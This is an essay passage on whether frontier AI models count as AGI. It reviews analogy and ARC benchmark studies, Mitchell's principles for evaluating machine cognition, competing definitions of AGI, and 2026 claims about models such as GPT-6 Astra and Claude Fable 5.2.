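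Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. You can see that b comes after t just by looking along the list, and GPT-4 almost always named the next or previous letter correctly when asked. They also thought that turning the puzzles into arithmetic defeated the puzzles' purpose, since Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. But GPT-4 handled the new order inconsistently. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters in the shuffled alphabet were, it was right only 11% of the time.

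The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 was missing something fairly small, because a system with no grasp of the analogy couldn't have used the positions once it had them. It's also fair to count the code as part of the system, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had included calling other software among frontier models' abilities. But keeping track of an unfamiliar order is a large part of what makes the puzzle new, so GPT-4 without code did have trouble with novelty.

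Counting is much less of an obstacle now. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models got 80% of letter-counting questions right without reasoning first and 99% with reasoning. GPT-5.4 got one question wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. Counting letters isn't quite the same as working with a shuffled alphabet, but it's close enough to suggest that the letter-string results are out of date. Those results come from models of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered without reasoning first.

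### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2023, before the letter-string studies, Mitchell's group also began testing models on puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, as *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic ideas, such as inside and outside. People got 91% of them right and GPT-4 got 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

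Two years later Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. ARC testers usually give models the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In this form o3 got 77% right, slightly more than the 73% people got on a single attempt. When given pictures instead, as people had been, o3 got 6% right, or 29% if it could run code.

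The researchers also had each model state its rule in words, and they judged the rules by hand. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it led Gemini to a wrong answer on the test grid.

When o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers to the text puzzles came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. The figure for people rises to 9% if we exclude the 19% of their correct answers whose rules the researchers couldn't classify. People also had no colour numbers to mislead them, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they did. Still, the gap is large, and the scores alone don't show it.

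When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the scores instead understated the models' ability. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%, and the models often misjudged the size of the grid. So they sometimes understood a puzzle and still failed it. Psychologists would say that their competence, or underlying ability, was better than their performance.

A later version of the paper includes a small altered-task experiment on a newer model, GPT-5.2. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, and changed nothing else. On the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the digits, and they are probably right, since the digits mean nothing in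 themselves. But GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the original puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, so it must have learned much more than how to handle the digits.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It got 63% of all the grids right. With an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have inferred some rules correctly and others only partly or not at all.

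Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models had similar internal representations for puzzles with the same kind of change, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the puzzles looked different. This is some evidence of real abstraction, though they haven't shown that the models use these representations to find their answers. They tested only models with publicly available weights, which are weaker than the best commercial ones, and they report no figure for how consistent people are.

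### Clever Hans and Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell made her general case about testing in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in late 2025, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. An official board studied him in 1904 and declared his abilities genuine. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans couldn't answer if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

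Mitchell thinks benchmark scores can mislead. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or the data may have included questions similar enough for the model to piece an answer together. The model may also be using a shortcut, as BERT did when words like "not" gave the answer away. And a test can be valid for people but not for machines, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted of the bar exam, partly because no person can memorise as much text as an LLM. Mitchell had made similar complaints in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a *Science* column published a few months before the Noema essay.

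She proposes six principles, drawn largely from research on babies and animals:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
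5. Distinguish performance from competence, since a capable system can fail for unrelated reasons.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

These principles don't favour sceptics. Webb and his co-authors relied on the fifth when they blamed GPT-4's failures on counting, and their exchange with Lewis and Mitchell is the kind that Mitchell says is common in psychology and rare in AI. Her comparison with Clever Hans is limited, though, because Hans lost his ability entirely when Pfungst removed the cue, whereas GPT-5.2 kept most of its score on the original ARC puzzles when the digits were removed.

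### What newer models can do

Mitchell complains that people dismiss studies of the present by speculating about the future. She has a point, but any conclusion drawn now depends heavily on the newer models.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC family, places the solver in small game-like environments whose rules it has to work out by acting in them. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

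That is a very large change in eight months. The gap between Astra's two scores is hard to interpret, because the standard setup may have hidden some of the model's competence, or the adapted setup may have done part of the task for it. Even on the standard setup, both models solve a large share of a test that frontier models almost completely failed in the spring.

Mitchell objects that high ARC scores don't show how a model got its answers. When o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, she asked whether it had learned the humanlike concepts the test was meant to measure, and argued that accuracy alone could overstate its ability. She wants more rigorous evaluation rather than harder benchmarks. Beger and colleagues didn't test models newer than GPT-5.2, but they say their argument applies to those too. It is a reason not to take the newer models' scores at face value, but it doesn't show that those models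 use shortcuts as often as o3 did.

Mathematics provides better evidence about novelty. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

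Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no existing proof for Claude to have seen. Claude also couldn't have picked up the answer from a questioner's cues, since nobody knew it. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The work was joint, so it doesn't show how Claude would have done alone. It also doesn't show how well Claude copes with novelty where no computer can check each step.

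In the write-up of her talk, Mitchell quotes other researchers' warning that solving Olympiad problems doesn't show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also needs common sense and adaptability. That warning was reasonable for a competition with set questions, but it has much less force against the Riemann proof, which experts had sought for more than 160 years. Mitchell discussed AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics on a podcast in August 2026, before that proof. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she considers AI an "alien intelligence" with non-human ways of thinking and believes we lack adequate methods for measuring it.

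### Which form of the objection survives

The claim that models fail at new tasks is no longer true of frontier models in general. It was partly true in 2023, when changing the alphabet or moving a blank in a puzzle caused a large drop in accuracy. Those failures were a good reason to doubt the word "competently" in the Noema essay, but not to call the models narrow, since they still solved many of the altered puzzles.

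Models are still uneven. Astra and Fable 5.2 fall well short of a full score on the standard version of a test in which people can solve every environment, and one of them belongs to the model family that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Agüera y Arcas already grants that LLMs are jagged, so unevenness is a problem for his thesis only if the weak spots are so common or basic that we would no longer call the ability general.

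The remaining claim is that models often succeed by unhumanlike means. Mitchell's group has good evidence for this in the models of 2025, and this version of the objection is the closest to her current view. But a method can be unhumanlike and still general. A calculator doesn't multiply as we do, yet it can multiply numbers nobody has multiplied before. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would dismiss the objection as prescriptive if it were only about how the models work.

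Mitchell's objection becomes empirical when it implies that a model will fail on altered tasks, as GPT-5.2 did when symbols replaced the digits. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A similar score with symbols would count against the objection, while a drop like GPT-5.2's would be evidence that the problem persists in a much stronger model.

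## Where definitions of AGI draw the line, and what they say of AI in 2026

People who agree about what the models of late 2026 can do may still disagree about whether to call them AGI, because they set different thresholds. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set one of the lowest. By their standard, a system is general once it can attempt almost any task a user describes and do a fair number of them competently, which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can easily do.

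### What people can typically do

Shane Legg said in 2023 that the Noema essay set a lower bar for AGI than he does. By AGI he means a system that does better than a typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do", a definition Marcus quotes in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, models can fail an ordinary task and still qualify if they can do plenty of others, while Legg's allows few such failures, if any.

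Shane Legg now calls this threshold "minimal AGI" and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Full AGI" would also include exceptional achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. To test for AGI, he would first give a system all the typical human tasks, then have teams of people spend months looking for weak points. If they found none, it would pass. Astra and Fable 5.2 would probably fail, since neither gets full marks on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and people can solve all of it.

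In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which he signed, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like full AGI than minimal AGI. But Legg and his co-directors wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, which would rule out minimal AGI too. They expect those gaps to close soon.

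Hassabis, one of those co-directors, has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI is given only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and must work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905. He expects AGI within two to three years, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). Hardly anyone alive could pass this test, so it makes more sense as a test of the best that human brains have done, and can't be one of the general intelligence that ordinary people have. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that AI is getting close to this standard, but Alpöge guided Claude much of the way.

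### A grid of levels

Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, tried to put such definitions in order. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI on generality and performance separately, much as Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of intelligence. A system is either narrow or general, and to count as general it must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They then grade its performance:

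- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Deep Blue is an Exceptional narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman one. A general system's grade is the highest level it reaches on most tasks. The LLMs of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI".

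Morris and colleagues also place the Noema definition at "Emerging AGI". They put Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. In a sense they accept Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, since the name "Emerging AGI" includes AGI. But they think Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They also say that an LLM that writes code or does maths unreliably is not yet good enough, however wide its range.

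The rating has not kept up with the models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the grid went no higher than Emerging. He agreed with that rating because the models of the time were worse than almost anyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, learning from experience over weeks, and dealing with people trying to cheat them. They also often failed at simple web navigation. Web navigation, at least, has probably improved, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

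It is hard to say whether late-2026 models have reached Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues explicitly leave open the questions of which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. Much of the grid's apparent precision comes from its percentiles, which you can't use until you have chosen the tasks.

A newer DeepMind framework goes some way towards choosing them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and say that several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests. They have also changed the comparison group, so the same system could look human-level on the new framework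 and fall short on the old one. For example, an AI could easily beat the median secondary-school graduate at reading a contract and still be worse than the median lawyer.

### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested account of how human mental abilities group together, and adapt psychologists' tests to ten domains. These cover knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory, speed, and visual and auditory processing. On a scale where 100% is the human level, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

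GPT-5 was near the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and maths, and far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. It was weakest at storing long-term memories. A model that forgets what you taught it when the chat ends lacks this ability, so the definition heavily penalises even systems that can do a great deal within one conversation.

The total score is less informative than the scores for each domain. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had warned against adding up the scorecard, and 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of what an adult can. A theory of how abilities group together in people also may not suit machines. Still, this is the only one of these definitions that comes with a score for a named model and breaks that score down by domain. The latest model the paper scores is GPT-5, which is well behind the frontier of late 2026. Todd doubted that even GPT-5.4, with software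 to help it remember and act, would reach 100% in every domain.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". The nearest thing to a direct measurement of this is the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

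The definition isn't met, even in this favourable case, because it requires outperforming professionals on most of the work, and Fable 5.2 did as well as a professional on only 41.3% of projects. A client who hired it would also have to check every project, because more than half would fall short. But the rise to that score took only thirteen months, and another year like it would take the score well past half.

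Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the matter, because the index covers only freelance projects that a person can do remotely. It leaves out nursing, construction and all other work done in person, though Mitchell suspects that OpenAI put "most" in its definition to exclude physical jobs. It also leaves out much of an ordinary office job, such as managing a budget for a year, calming an angry colleague, or noticing that the boss has asked for the wrong thing.

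Applied to the frontier models of late 2026, the definitions come out roughly like this:

| Definition | What the AI must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Attempt almost any information task, with some competence | Yes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do virtually all the cognitive tasks people typically can | Probably not yet |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Unclear, no current rating |
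| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not by GPT-5's score of 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Make a great discovery without hints | Untested |

### The claim renewed in *Nature*

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a claim much like the Noema essay's, but argued it more fully. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It assumes that individual people have this ability, although nobody is perfect or can do everything. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides it, but evidence accumulates. The researchers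 think we now have at least as much evidence of intelligence from LLMs as we ask of people, and that demanding more would be biased.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in the university's account of the essay. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They said frontier models had reached both. The highest tier is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require and few people ever achieve. The Riemann proof nine months later arguably belongs in that tier, at least as joint work.

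The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that when a person answers hard questions well, we conclude that they are intelligent by inference to the best explanation. That inference should use everything we know, including how the thing was made. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they know that people have been making convincing fakes. Maudlin adds that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent.

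He's right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a look-up table before someone had found one. The altered-task experiments also count against the look-up table, because the better models' scores mostly fell but didn't collapse.

Chen and his co-authors answer several objections. They argue that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. They compare LLMs' tendency to make things up to people's false memories. They argue that LLMs can be intelligent without setting their own goals, since the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They also think intelligence doesn't require a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent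 even if we knew it only by radio. LLMs need far more data than a child, but Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year.

The last answer is the least convincing because it works only for existing skills. A general intelligence also has to learn new ones, and it matters a lot whether that takes ten examples or ten million. The philosopher Daniel Story also found a problem with the reply about bodies. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and some of these involve controlling a body, then the alien on the radio might be intelligent without meeting that definition of AGI.

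### The reply to Chen and colleagues

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and his co-authors have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite a 2007 paper in which Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar data, so a model that scores high may not do as well at real work.

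They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they haven't seen before, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In one experiment, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

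The news experiment is good evidence because false confidence is a fault whatever causes it, and average scores can hide it. The general point about processes is weaker, because the definition they take from Legg and Hutter mentions only achieving goals, not how an agent achieves them. If that is the original standard, a system that achieved enough goals would meet it regardless of its method.

Some of their evidence is also less convincing now. They played down AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems may have stayed open through obscurity, which could not be said of the Riemann hypothesis. They said that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but a score of 41.3% on real freelance projects suggests that models have since improved a good deal. They also cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66%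 over ten years, but that figure depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was not unreasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from a report of the briefing and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman later said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

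The AGI Society, which researchers in the field run, said in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's results with tests proposed over the years, and noted that nobody had tried some of these on Astra. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different models. OpenAI had just announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, but a stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

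OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and Astra doesn't meet that definition if it can match a professional on only about a fifth of freelance projects. When someone asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said no contract depended on it any more.

Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, it would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had been achieved. The companies removed that condition in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments now run through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison (2026), who has followed the wording of the agreement, took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark supports that reading.

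### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Marcus has accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Chen and his co-authors, and Legg of doing so. He called Legg's phrase about typical human performance a subtle redefinition. On the other side, Agüera y Arcas complains that people used to compare AI with one person and now compare it with everyone at once. Chen and his co-authors say that critics ask more of machines than of people.

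Early definitions of AGI set at least two different standards. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that could rival the human brain and work almost anywhere that "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". A decade later, the book that popularized the term set a much lower standard. It described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Late-2026 models plausibly meet most of the second definition, depending on how you interpret "self-understanding", but they don't meet the first. So both sides can cite an early definition that supports them.

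Legg doesn't seem to have contradicted himself. Morris and colleagues report that he and Goertzel originally described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which is very close to what he says now. Marcus was comparing Legg's phrase with a discussion the two had a year earlier, so he may have a case about that conversation, but his case about the history of the term is weaker.

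Moving a goalpost is sometimes reasonable. It would have been silly to call Deep Blue an AGI just because people had once thought that chess needed general intelligence. Moving it becomes suspicious when someone does so after every success without ever saying what would be enough. Unlike Huang and Brockman, Marcus has said what would be enough. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten difficult tasks and agreed that an AI that did eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

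### Should people stop using the term?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term is too confused to be a useful goal, and they would rather people named specific ones. People who say they are working towards AGI seem to agree, but they often have different things in mind. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that a destination can be clear from far away even if its boundaries are vague, and that people dispute it only when they arrive. If you are driving from Edinburgh to London, it doesn't matter that people disagree about where London begins.

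Irving's reply explains rather well why the quarrel got worse as the models got better. It also defends the researchers of 2001, who could work towards general AI without defining it exactly. But it works best when everyone has the same goal. The standards set by Legg (a typical person), OpenAI (a workforce) and Hassabis (Einstein) looked alike when AI was far from meeting any of them, but they have turned out to be quite different. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that its best public version fell short on most freelance projects.

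*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that any single scale for measuring it would be arbitrary. If so, machines can be far ahead of us in some ways and behind us in others for a long time, and AGI will have no single arrival date.

Todd therefore suggests more precise milestones where possible, such as AI that can automate its own research or do most remote jobs as cheaply as a skilled person. These are still somewhat imprecise, but two people who disagree about whether an AI can do most remote jobs at least know what evidence to look for. He doesn't expect people to stop using the word, and he advises anyone who hears it to check what the speaker means.
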